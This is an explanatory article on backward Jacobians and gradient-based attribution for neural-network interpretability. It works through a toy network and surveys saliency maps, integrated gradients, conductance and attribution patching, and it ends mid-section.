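# Backward Jacobians: tracing the influence of features through a neural network

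## Jacobians, the chain rule and the backward pass

A backward Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how later quantities in a neural network respond to small changes in earlier ones. It is called "backward" because a program first runs the network from input to output, then computes the derivatives from the output back towards the input. Engineers use this procedure in training to find the direction in which to adjust each weight. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, keep the weights fixed and use the same procedure to estimate how much each internal part contributes to later parts and to the final output.

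The main advantage of backward Jacobians is that a single backward pass estimates the effect of every internal unit in a model. The obvious alternative, changing a unit and running the model again, takes at least one run per unit, and a large language model has a great many units. The backward estimate is exact only for vanishingly small changes. Much of the research since about 2013, when the method was used to mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier, has been about how much this limitation matters in practice and how to reduce its effect. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using backward Jacobians to draw graphs of influence among the features inside language models.

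### The parts of a transformer

Most of the recent work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out much of the vocabulary that interpretability researchers now use to describe how a transformer processes these vectors. The vector at each position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds to it without overwriting it.

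The layers alternate between two kinds. An *attention layer* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of vectors derived from them. An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to the width of the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

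An *activation* is any number the network computes while it runs on a particular input, unlike a weight, which stays the same across inputs. A *feature* is a direction or unit inside the network whose activation can be read as a single number. It can be a neuron in an MLP layer, or a direction in the residual stream, whose activation is the dot product of the stream with that direction. Much of the recent work uses a third kind, the units of small sparse models that researchers train separately to split a network's activations into parts that are easier to interpret.

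### A network small enough to do by hand

Five lines of arithmetic are enough to show how the method works:

```
a1 = 2
a2 = 1
h  = 3·a1 − 4·a2     = 2
m  = ReLU(h)         = 2
y  = a1 + 2·m − a2   = 5
```

Here a1 and a2 stand for two features in the residual stream, and y stands for a logit. The lines for h and m make up an MLP layer with one neuron. The neuron's input h, the *pre-activation*, is a weighted sum. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last line multiplies the neuron's output by 2 and adds it to what a1 and a2 contribute directly.

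The derivative dy/da1 is the change in y per unit change in a1, for a very small change. If a1 rises from 2 to 2.1, h and m both become 2.3, and y becomes 2.1 + 4.6 − 1 = 5.7. y has risen by 0.7, seven times the change in a1, so dy/da1 = 7.

The *chain rule* gives the same number without a second run. We multiply the slopes of the steps along each route from one quantity to another, then add the products if there are several routes. There are two routes from a1 to y. The first goes straight into the last line and has slope 1. The second goes through the neuron. Along it, h changes by 3 for each unit of a1, m changes by 1 for each unit of h (the slope of ReLU at a positive input), and y changes by 2 for each unit of m, so the slope is 3 × 1 × 2 = 6. So dy/da1 = 1 + 6 = 7. For a2, the straight route has slope −1 and the route through the neuron has slope −4 × 1 × 2 = −8, so dy/da2 = −9.

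Interpretability researchers need to know both the *direct influence* of one feature on another, which passes through no other feature in the analysis, and the *total influence*, which includes all routes. With a1, a2 and m as the features, a1 influences y directly at a rate of 1 and in total at a rate of 7. The direct influence depends on which features the researcher lists. If m is left out, the route through the neuron no longer passes through a listed feature, so the direct influence of a1 on y also becomes 7. An ordinary backward pass computes total influence. To compute direct influence, later methods use stop-gradients, which block chosen routes by treating a computed value as a constant.

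These slopes hold only near the point where they were computed. If a2 rises from 1 to 2, a derivative of −9 implies that y will fall from 5 to −4. But h falls to −2, so the neuron outputs zero and y falls only to 0. The slope is −9 until a2 reaches 1.5, where h hits zero and the neuron switches off. After that, y falls at a rate of only 1. ReLU has no single slope at the corner, where h is zero. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation*, set the slope to 0 there and note that the chain rule with conventions of this kind still returns the true gradient at almost every input. Corners therefore rarely make the derivative itself wrong, but they make it unreliable for estimating the effect of large steps that cross them.

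### From single derivatives to a matrix

A *Jacobian* collects the derivatives of several later quantities in one matrix, with a row for each later quantity and a column for each earlier one. For m and y as functions of a1 and a2 it has four entries:

| | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|
| m | 3 | −4 |
| y | 7 | −9 |

In this form the chain rule becomes matrix multiplication. We can split the toy network into two stages. The first stage takes (a1, a2), passes both through unchanged and also computes m, so its Jacobian has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −4). The second stage computes y from (a1, a2, m), and its Jacobian is the row (1, −1, 2). Multiplying the second Jacobian by the first gives 1·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) + 2·(3, −4) = (7, −9).

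The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) come from carrying a1 and a2 along, as the residual stream does in a transformer. A layer that adds its output to the stream has a Jacobian of the form I + J, where I is the identity matrix (from the stream carried along unchanged) and J is the Jacobian of the layer's own output. The Jacobian of a stack of L layers is then the product (I + J_L) … (I + J_2)(I + J_1). Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum of 2^L terms, one for each choice of which layers to go through and which to bypass. With 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, L is 64 and there are about 18 billion billion routes, even counting each layer as a single step.

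Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives the general rule, which he calls Bauer's formula. The derivative of any output with respect to any input is the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the slopes along each path. This is a good definition of total influence, but computing it path by path is impractical because the work typically grows exponentially with the depth of the calculation. The paths share most of their steps, so practical methods avoid this growth by computing each shared piece once.

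### Forward and reverse accumulation

The chain rule can be applied in two natural orders that reuse intermediate results. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) surveys both. *Forward accumulation* gives one chosen input a derivative of 1 and every other input a derivative of 0, then computes each quantity's derivative with respect to the chosen input alongside its ordinary value. In the toy network, starting with 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 gives derivatives of 3·1 − 4·0 = 3 for h, 3 for m, and 1 + 2·3 − 0 = 7 for y. Finding the derivatives with respect to a2 takes a second pass, starting with 0 for a1 and 1 for a2, which gives −4 for h, −4 for m, and 0 + 2·(−4) − 1 = −9 for y.

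*Reverse accumulation* finds how fast one chosen output would change with each quantity in the network. The program first runs the network forward and keeps the values. It then gives the chosen output a derivative of 1 and goes back through the lines in reverse. The derivative for any quantity is a sum over the places where the network uses it. Each term is the derivative already found at that place times the slope of the step leading there. Starting from y = 1, the derivative for m is 2, because m enters y once with weight 2. The derivative for h is 2 × 1 = 2. The network uses a1 in y with slope 1 and in h with slope 3, so its derivative is 1·1 + 2·3 = 7. For a2 it is 1·(−1) + 2·(−4) = −9.

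| Quantity | Value | Forward pass from a1 | Forward pass from a2 | Backward pass from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −9 |
| h | 2 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| m | 2 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| y | 5 | 7 | −9 | 1 |

A forward pass fills in one forward column from top to bottom, computing how every value in the network responds to one input. A backward pass fills in the backward column from bottom to top, computing how one output responds to every value. For a Jacobian with n inputs and k outputs, forward accumulation takes n passes and reverse accumulation takes k. The toy network has two inputs and one output, so a single backward pass gives both derivatives, 7 and −9.

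The backward column also contains the entries for h and m, which require no extra computation. Training uses these derivatives only as intermediate steps in computing the gradients for the weights. Interpretability work is often interested in the derivatives themselves, because one backward pass from a logit gives its derivative with respect to every activation, at every layer, that could have affected it.

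This use is close to the original one. According to Griewank, Seppo Linnainmaa got the idea in 1970 while working on rounding errors. A computer makes a tiny error at each step of a long calculation, and Linnainmaa wanted to know how much each error changes the final result. Interpretability researchers ask the same question about changes to features. Linnainmaa did not present the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and he published some of the results in English only in 1976. He may not have been the first, since the chemical engineer Gerardi Ostrowski had used the same method some five years earlier.

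According to Baydin and colleagues, forward accumulation as a general method dates from a 1964 paper by Wengert. Werbos stated the reverse method more formally in 1974, and in 1980 Speelpenning wrote the first software that automatically applied it to ordinary programs. Machine-learning researchers reinvented the method several times under the name backpropagation, until Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous in 1986.

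### Vector-Jacobian products

A backward pass starts from a single number. When the later quantity of interest is a vector, such as the residual stream at some position, we must first reduce it to a number, usually by taking a weighted sum of its entries. If v is the vector of weights and J is the Jacobian, the backward pass returns the *vector-Jacobian product* vᵀJ, which is the sum of the rows of J weighted by the entries of v.

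For the table for m and y above, the weights v = (−2, 1) give the weighted sum y − 2m, and the product is −2·(3, −4) + 1·(7, −9) = (1, −1). These are the direct influences of a1 and a2 on y, because subtracting 2m from y cancels the influence that passes through the neuron. The weights (1, 0) return the row for m and (0, 1) the row for y, so getting the full matrix takes one backward pass per row.

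Forward accumulation computes the Jacobian-vector product Ju, which gives the response of all the outputs when the inputs move in a direction u. The documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, describes forward accumulation as building a Jacobian one column at a time and reverse accumulation as building it one row at a time.

The backward pass saves computation through the order in which it multiplies the Jacobians. Suppose each layer has a Jacobian of 4,096 by 4,096. Multiplying two such matrices in the textbook way takes about 69 billion multiplications. Multiplying a row vector by one of them takes about 17 million, and the result is another row vector, which can be used for the next layer down. In practice the program does not write out the layer Jacobians. For a ReLU, it sets the vector's entries to zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative. For a weight matrix, it multiplies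 by the transpose of the weights, which are already in memory.

A single well-chosen v is often enough. If v is the row of the unembedding matrix for a certain token, the weighted sum is that token's logit. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) uses this to measure how strongly each token of a prompt affects a prediction. Computing the full Jacobian from one input position to the final hidden state would take as many backward passes as the state has entries, but with v fixed, one pass gives a score for every input position.

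### What one gradient costs

Without reverse accumulation, the simple way to estimate the derivatives of one output with respect to n quantities is to change each quantity slightly in turn and rerun the computation, which takes n + 1 runs including the original. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe, who wrote in 1982 that carefully written code usually needs only about 1.5 times as much computation for a function and its gradient as for the function alone. Wolfe called the belief that it takes about n + 1 times as much a common misconception.

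*The Complexity of Partial Derivatives* (Baur and Strassen, 1983) proves two bounds for rational functions, which can be computed using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Computing such a function and all its partial derivatives together takes at most three times as many multiplications and divisions as computing the function alone, not counting multiplications by constants. If every operation counts equally, the total is at most four times as many operations. Neither bound depends on the number of variables.

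The factor of three comes from the multiplications. Computing u = v × w takes one multiplication. On the way back, the program multiplies the derivative with respect to u by w to get the contribution to v's derivative, and by v to get the contribution to w's. This brings the total to three, however many other variables the calculation contains. Baur and Strassen concluded that inverting a matrix is not much harder than computing its determinant, even though the determinant is a single number. This is because the derivatives of the determinant with respect to the matrix's entries already contain the inverse.

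Later authors extended the result to other functions and got similar constants. Griewank (1989), in *On Automatic Differentiation*, showed that computing any gradient takes at most five times as much computation as evaluating the function. Bolte and colleagues also arrive at five for programs that mix ordinary arithmetic with exponentials, logarithms and ReLUs. Their bound therefore covers networks that are not differentiable everywhere, which the older theorems did not. Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed bound of six and a typical value between two and three. The constants differ largely because each author counts different operations and weights them differently.

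Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a standard test function from physics, the Helmholtz free energy of a mixed fluid. With 50 variables, computing the gradient by nudging took about 29 times as long as evaluating the function itself, forward accumulation took 7.7 times as long, and reverse accumulation took just under twice as long. The ratio for reverse accumulation was 2.2 with 8 variables, so adding variables did not increase it. These results fit the pattern the theorems predict, but they come from a small example on one machine, and Griewank warns that overheads can push real running times well above the ratio of operation counts.

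### The memory bill

Reverse accumulation saves arithmetic but uses more memory than forward accumulation. The slope of a ReLU depends on the sign of its input, and the slope of a product depends on the other factor. The backward pass needs these values in the reverse of the order in which the forward run produced them, so the program has to store them until the backward pass uses them. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward run. Forward accumulation uses each slope as soon as it is computed and can then discard it. According to the JAX documentation, the memory needed for forward accumulation does not depend on the depth of the calculation, while the memory needed for reverse accumulation grows with depth.

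The standard remedy is *checkpointing*, storing a few of the values and recomputing the rest. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) applied it to deep networks in general in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*. Their method divides a network of n layers into s equal segments and stores only the output of each segment. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the method reruns that segment from the stored output of the one before it and keeps the inner values until the backward pass has used them. Memory therefore holds about s stored outputs plus the values of the n/s layers in one segment. This total, s + n/s, is smallest when s is the square root of n. A 64-layer network then needs room for about 16 layers' values instead of 64.

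The technique requires one additional forward run in total. Chen and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes nearly twice as long as a forward pass, so the extra run adds about a third to the total time. On a 1,000-layer image network, the technique cut memory from 48 gigabytes to 7. Applying it recursively within each segment reduces memory to the order of log n but increases forward computation to the order of n log n. Chen and colleagues did not expect many people to want that tradeoff.

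### A full Jacobian onto the residual stream

Computing a full Jacobian can take much more work than computing a gradient. Griewank stresses that there is no "cheap Jacobian principle", and he proves it with a one-line function. The function takes the sine of a weighted sum of n inputs and multiplies the result by k different constants to get k outputs. Evaluating it takes about n + k multiplications. Its Jacobian has n × k entries, generally all different, and filling them in takes n × k multiplications. Reordering the calculation can't bring this below n × k steps, because every entry has to be written down. In general, for a function with k outputs, computing the Jacobian by reverse accumulation takes up to k times as much work as computing a gradient. Orders that mix forward and backward steps sometimes take less, but finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient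 method for it.

In a transformer with seven or eight billion weights, the residual stream commonly has 4,096 entries. Computing the full Jacobian onto the stream at one target position and layer then takes 4,096 backward passes, one for each entry of the target. Chen and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the full Jacobian takes about as much computation as 8,200 forward passes up to that layer. A single gradient takes about as much as three, including the forward pass that must come first.

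Each of the 4,096 backward passes goes through every layer below the target and, through the attention layers, reaches every earlier position. Together they give the Jacobian from each earlier layer and position to the target. Forward accumulation would need a separate set of 4,096 passes for each layer and position where a change might start, or about 131 million passes for 32 layers and 1,000 positions. Forward accumulation is the natural choice for finding how one early position affects everything after it, because one set of forward passes then covers all the later layers and positions.

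Storing full Jacobians becomes difficult before computing them does. One 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so a matrix for each of 1,000 positions and 32 layers takes more than 500 billion numbers, dozens of times as many as the model has weights. Researchers who compute full Jacobians therefore have to restrict them to a few layers or positions, or keep a running average.

Running backward passes in a batch can take much less time than running them one after another, though the amount of computation is the same. All the backward passes from one target use the same stored activations, so a program can send many vectors back through the network together. In an example in the JAX documentation, on a very small model, 128 vector-Jacobian products took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.5 milliseconds as a batch. Batching gives a larger speedup on small problems, because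 overhead takes up most of the time when the products are computed one by one. In a large model, each vector in the batch also needs its own memory during the backward pass.

The full matrix is often unnecessary. Each feature's pre-activation is one number, so if the targets are 50 features at one position, 50 backward passes are enough, regardless of the stream's width or the number of upstream sources. Computing the full Jacobian takes fewer backward passes only when the features that read the stream at that position and layer outnumber its 4,096 entries. One can then compute the matrix once and multiply it by the direction in which each feature reads the stream to get that feature's row.

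## From input saliency to influence between internal units, 2013 to 2021

Researchers first used gradients to explain the predictions of image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for one class. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of each weight gives the ranking. A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so they used the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, evaluated at the image in question. Their *saliency map*, computed in one backward pass, shows the absolute value of this derivative at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the colour channels.

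The maps contained information about where objects were, although the network had been trained only on class labels. Simonyan and colleagues treated the most salient 5% of pixels as a first guess at the object and the least salient 30% as background, then used a colour-based segmentation program to label the rest. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this gave an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which had been trained on object locations, got 29.9%, but the saliency method did better than the group's own fully supervised entry from 2012 (50.0%). These results are decent evidence that gradients are large in roughly the right region, but they provide little evidence about whether individual pixels are ranked correctly.

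### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures the *sensitivity* of the output to a feature, while the feature's *contribution* is how much of the current output is due to it. A feature with a large weight and a value of zero has high sensitivity but contributes nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that people debugging linear models look at each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. The equivalent for a deep network is *gradient times input* or, for an internal feature, *gradient times activation*. This product estimates, to first order, how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero.

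In the toy network, a1 = 2 with a derivative of 7, so its gradient times activation is 14. But setting a1 to zero lowers y by only 6, from 5 to −1. As a1 falls, the neuron's input reaches zero at a1 = 4/3 and the ReLU switches off. From there y falls at a rate of 1, while the estimate uses a rate of 7 throughout. For a2 the estimate of −9 is correct, because the neuron stays on as a2 goes to zero and y rises from 5 to 14. The error for a1 is large enough that gradient times activation ranks a1 above a2 by magnitude, while ablation ranks a2 higher.

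A gradient can also understate an input's influence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x is assigned no influence even though the output depends entirely on it. Researchers call this *saturation*.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this by measuring the slope along the whole route from a reference input, the *baseline*, to the actual input. We divide the route into small steps, multiply the slope at each step by the step's size, and add up the results. Suppose a1 moves from 0 to 2 while a2 stays at 1. The slope is 1 until a1 reaches 4/3 and 7 for the remaining 2/3, so the total is 1 × 4/3 + 7 × 2/3 = 6, which matches the ablation.

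When several inputs move, *integrated gradients* moves them together in a straight line. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

```
IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα,   with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)
```

By the chain rule, the sum of these terms over all inputs is the integral of the rate at which F changes along the line. The scores therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the scores' total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Each point needs its own backward pass, so the method loses much of the computational advantage of gradients.

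The scores helped to find at least one fault. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, several atoms got identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which treated atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of bonds of each type.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued for integrated gradients from axioms, one of which is that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which replace derivatives with rules of their own, can violate this axiom. Other paths between baseline and input also give complete scores, but only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. There are counterexamples to the claim that this makes integrated gradients the unique choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023),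 in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, recovered uniqueness under other sets of axioms and within a restricted class of methods. How persuasive this is depends on the axioms. For the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs could change gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

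The choice of baseline matters at least as much. If we move both toy features from a baseline of zero, a1 and a2 grow in proportion, so the neuron's input stays positive along the line and the slopes never change. Integrated gradients then returns 14 and −9, the same values as gradient times activation.

| Score | a1 | a2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 14 | −9 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
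| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 14 | −9 | 5 |
| Fall in y when the feature alone is set to zero | 6 | −9 | −3 |

Both sets of integrated gradients are complete, since y is −1 at the first baseline and 0 at the second. So completeness does not guarantee that a score predicts the effect of removing one feature. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black picture, which scores near zero and shows no object. For text, they set the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) to zero, though they admitted that this does not correspond to any valid text. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, also lists padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text as baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

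### Sanity checks and noisy gradients

A heat map that highlights a dog's face looks convincing even if it has little to do with how the network recognised the dog. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the second trains the network on randomly shuffled labels. Both change what the network has learned, so the maps should change too. According to Bau Lab, plain gradients and integrated gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which alters the backward rule at each ReLU to get cleaner pictures, produced similar images for trained and random networks, and the related Guided GradCAM mostly detected edges.

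These results count against two popular ways of altering the backward pass, but not against the ordinary derivative. However, a method can pass these tests and still estimate effects badly. In the toy network, gradient times activation depends on every weight along the way, so it would change if we randomised them, yet it overestimates the effect of a1 by more than a factor of two.

Removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in the output is a more direct test. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted it because the output could drop simply because the altered image may be unlike anything in training. Hooker and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with the ROAR benchmark, which removes those pixels from the training images and retrains the network from scratch. Many popular methods did no better than a random choice of pixels, according to Bau Lab. It's less clear what this implies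 about the original network, since a retrained one can learn to rely on the remaining pixels.

Another complaint was that gradients in deep networks are noisy, which makes saliency maps look speckled. SmoothGrad (2017) averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients also averages gradients, but at points along a line. Both methods depend less on the gradient at any single point, but they require one backward pass for every point in the average.

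### Token-level attribution in 2026

In language models the inputs are tokens, and recent results favour the plain gradient more than this history would suggest. The Jacobian Scopes of Liu and colleagues score all the tokens of a prompt in one backward pass. The score of token t is the length of vᵀJ_t, where J_t is the Jacobian from the token's embedding to the final hidden state. This length is the largest first-order change along v that a perturbation of fixed size to the embedding can cause. There are three choices of v:

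- *Semantic Scope* uses the target token's row of the unembedding matrix, which makes it essentially a saliency map for text.
- *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small change to the final hidden state most alters the whole predicted distribution. A program can find this direction from the unembedding matrix and the predicted probabilities.
- *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of the hidden state itself. Making the hidden state longer without turning it scales up all the logits and sharpens the prediction, so this version measures influence on the model's confidence.

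In one example, Semantic Scope traced the prediction that a person was a "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

Liu and colleagues tested the rankings on six models with one to four billion weights. They replaced the embeddings of the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where predicting the last word requires the wider context, and 1,000 German-to-English translations. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for two of the models. More negative scores are better.

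| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −0.61 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.12 | −0.77 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −0.78 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −0.80 | −1.81 | −1.20 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −0.76 | −1.78 | −0.99 |

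The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on translation with Gemma-3 4B. The comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, and used the same passages to pick them and to run the significance tests. When they replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 cases, but most of the differences on the Gemma models became tiny. Semantic Scope, the Scope closest to the 2013 method, beat integrated gradients in 7 of the 12 cases in the original test.

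Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of integrated gradients to the all-zero baseline. Near it, the input is unlike the model's training data, and the gradients are so large that they dominate the integral. These gradients are concentrated on the earliest tokens, which Liu and colleagues explain by transformers' tendency to give the first positions a lot of attention regardless of content. The explanation fits their plots for one prompt. Integrated gradients also took 20 times as many backward passes. But the test did not account for the method's completeness, because it reduced each token's vector of scores to its length, which discards the signs.

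So a single local gradient is now a reasonable default for ranking the tokens of a prompt, at least in models of this size. Fisher and Temperature Scope also do well, and neither requires specifying the correct token. None of these scores shows which internal features the influence passes through.

### Influence and conductance of internal units

Researchers began to score internal units systematically in 2018. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, cut a network at some layer into a lower part h, which computes the layer's activations z, and an upper part g, which computes the output from them. The influence of unit j is its average derivative over a chosen distribution P of inputs:

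```
influence_j = ∫ ∂g/∂z_j P(x) dx,   with the slope taken at z = h(x)
```

If P is a single image, this is the ordinary gradient. If P covers all images of one class, the measure identifies units that matter to the class in general. The output can also be a difference between two scores. When it was the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential unit in one layer of the image classifier VGG16 responded mostly to the region around the car's hard top.

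To test the rankings, Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential units, both positive and negative, in a layer of 4,096, turned off the rest, and measured the share of a class's images that the network recognised. For chainsaws this share rose from 14% in the full network to 71%, and for pelicans from 65% to 95%, with no false positives on any of the five classes reported. Choosing units by their average activation gave only 21% and 79%, which suggests that an active unit need not affect the answer much. For both rankings, these are the best results from a search over how many units to keep.

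Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to internal units instead. Their *conductance* is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through a hidden unit z:

```
conductance_z = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂z)(∂z/∂x_i) dα
```

If all the influence passes through a layer, the conductances of the units in that layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the toy network, as a1 goes from 0 to 2 with a2 fixed, m goes from 0 to 2 and affects y at a rate of 2, so m's conductance is 4. The direct path from a1 to y adds 2, so y changes by 6 in total.

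The original implementation of conductance needed custom operations and scaled poorly. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) simplifies the formula by showing that (x_i − x′_i) × ∂z/∂x_i, summed over the inputs, is the rate at which z changes along the line. Conductance is therefore the slope of the output with respect to z, multiplied by each small change in z and summed along the line, which standard gradient code can compute. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies this version to a transformer that ranks search results, and later work on language models applied integrated gradients to whole model components.

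Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures on an image classifier with 5,484 filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places) and on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. They removed filters one at a time, using highly ranked filters in the image network and filters from the convolutional layer in the sentiment network. They then correlated the scores with the change in the output over 100 inputs.

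| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues discount the last row because removing one filter is close to taking a gradient with a large step, which favours gradient times activation. Their objection is fair if the aim is to divide up the whole output, but for predicting what removing a unit will do, this row is the most useful result in the paper, because the gradient method that needs the least computation did best. Conductance was better for choosing filters to tell classes apart. With five filters per task, simple classifiers reached 69% accuracy with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the gap shrank to 88% against 84%. Each task had only about 100 test images.

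Their example of gradient times activation overshooting contains a slip. A unit with value z feeds max(z − 1, 0), and they place z just below 1, where the slope is zero. The argument works for z just above 1. At z = 1.01, the output and the conductance from a baseline of zero are both 0.01, while gradient times activation is 1.01.

The negative correlation for internal influence led to a dispute. Dhamdhere and colleagues had averaged the derivative along the line from the baseline, without multiplying by how far the unit moved. If a unit moves down and the output moves down with it, the derivative is positive while the contribution is negative, which they considered a defect. Leino and colleagues replied that the criticism assumes completeness, which a measure of sensitivity need not satisfy. They added that integrated gradients can depend on inputs far from the data, where a network's behaviour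 is unpredictable. In the toy example, m has an influence of 2 and a conductance of 4, and both numbers are correct. The dispute is mostly about whether to measure the effect of a small change in m, as influence does, or m's share of a particular change in y, as conductance does.

A score for one unit doesn't show which route its influence takes. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) addresses this for BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. It extends the averaged gradients of Leino and colleagues to *patterns*, which are sets of paths from an input word to the output through chosen internal nodes. In the toy network, the path from a1 to y through m accounts for 6 of the total slope of 7.

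BERT has far too many paths to list, so the method searches greedily. It begins with a broad pattern and adds nodes that keep the pattern's influence high, until the pattern describes a specific path. A greedy search can miss a strong path if a weaker one seems better at an early step. The search also has to start again for each input word and target.

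## Attribution patching: ranking components with one backward pass, 2023 to 2024

*Activation patching* is an experiment that measures the effect of changing part of a network, which gradient scores only estimate. Researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy a single activation from one run into the other, and let the rest of the model recompute. The resulting change in the output is the effect of that activation.

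A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The *metric*, a number that summarises the behaviour, is usually the logit of one name minus the logit of the other. Much of the model does the same thing on both prompts, such as recognising English or predicting a name. Patching filters out those parts and identifies the ones that track who gave the bag.

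Each patch takes one forward pass, which becomes impractical for small components because there are so many of them. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

### A linear estimate of every patch

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the patches at once from a gradient. Take one of the prompts as the base run and treat the metric as a function of a single activation a, with everything else about the prompt held fixed. Patching moves a from its value on the base prompt to its value on the other prompt. If the metric were a straight line between those values, the change would be the distance moved times the slope:

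```
estimated effect = (a_other − a_base) · ∂metric/∂a,   with the slope taken on the base run
```

If a is a vector, such as the output of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Attribution patching runs one forward pass on each prompt to get the two values of every activation, and one backward pass from the metric on the base run to get every slope. Scoring a component then takes only a subtraction and a dot product. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching's three passes take about as much computation as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

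If the replacement value is zero, the estimate is the negative of the gradient times the activation. Kramár and colleagues point out that researchers who prune networks have used similar formulas since 2016.

In the toy network, suppose that a1 is 2 on the base prompt and 1 on the other, while a2 is 1 on both:

| Patched quantity | Base value | Other value | Slope of y | Estimated change in y | True change in y |
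|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | −7 | −5 |
| h (neuron's input) | 2 | −1 | 2 | −6 | −4 |
| m (neuron's output) | 2 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −4 |

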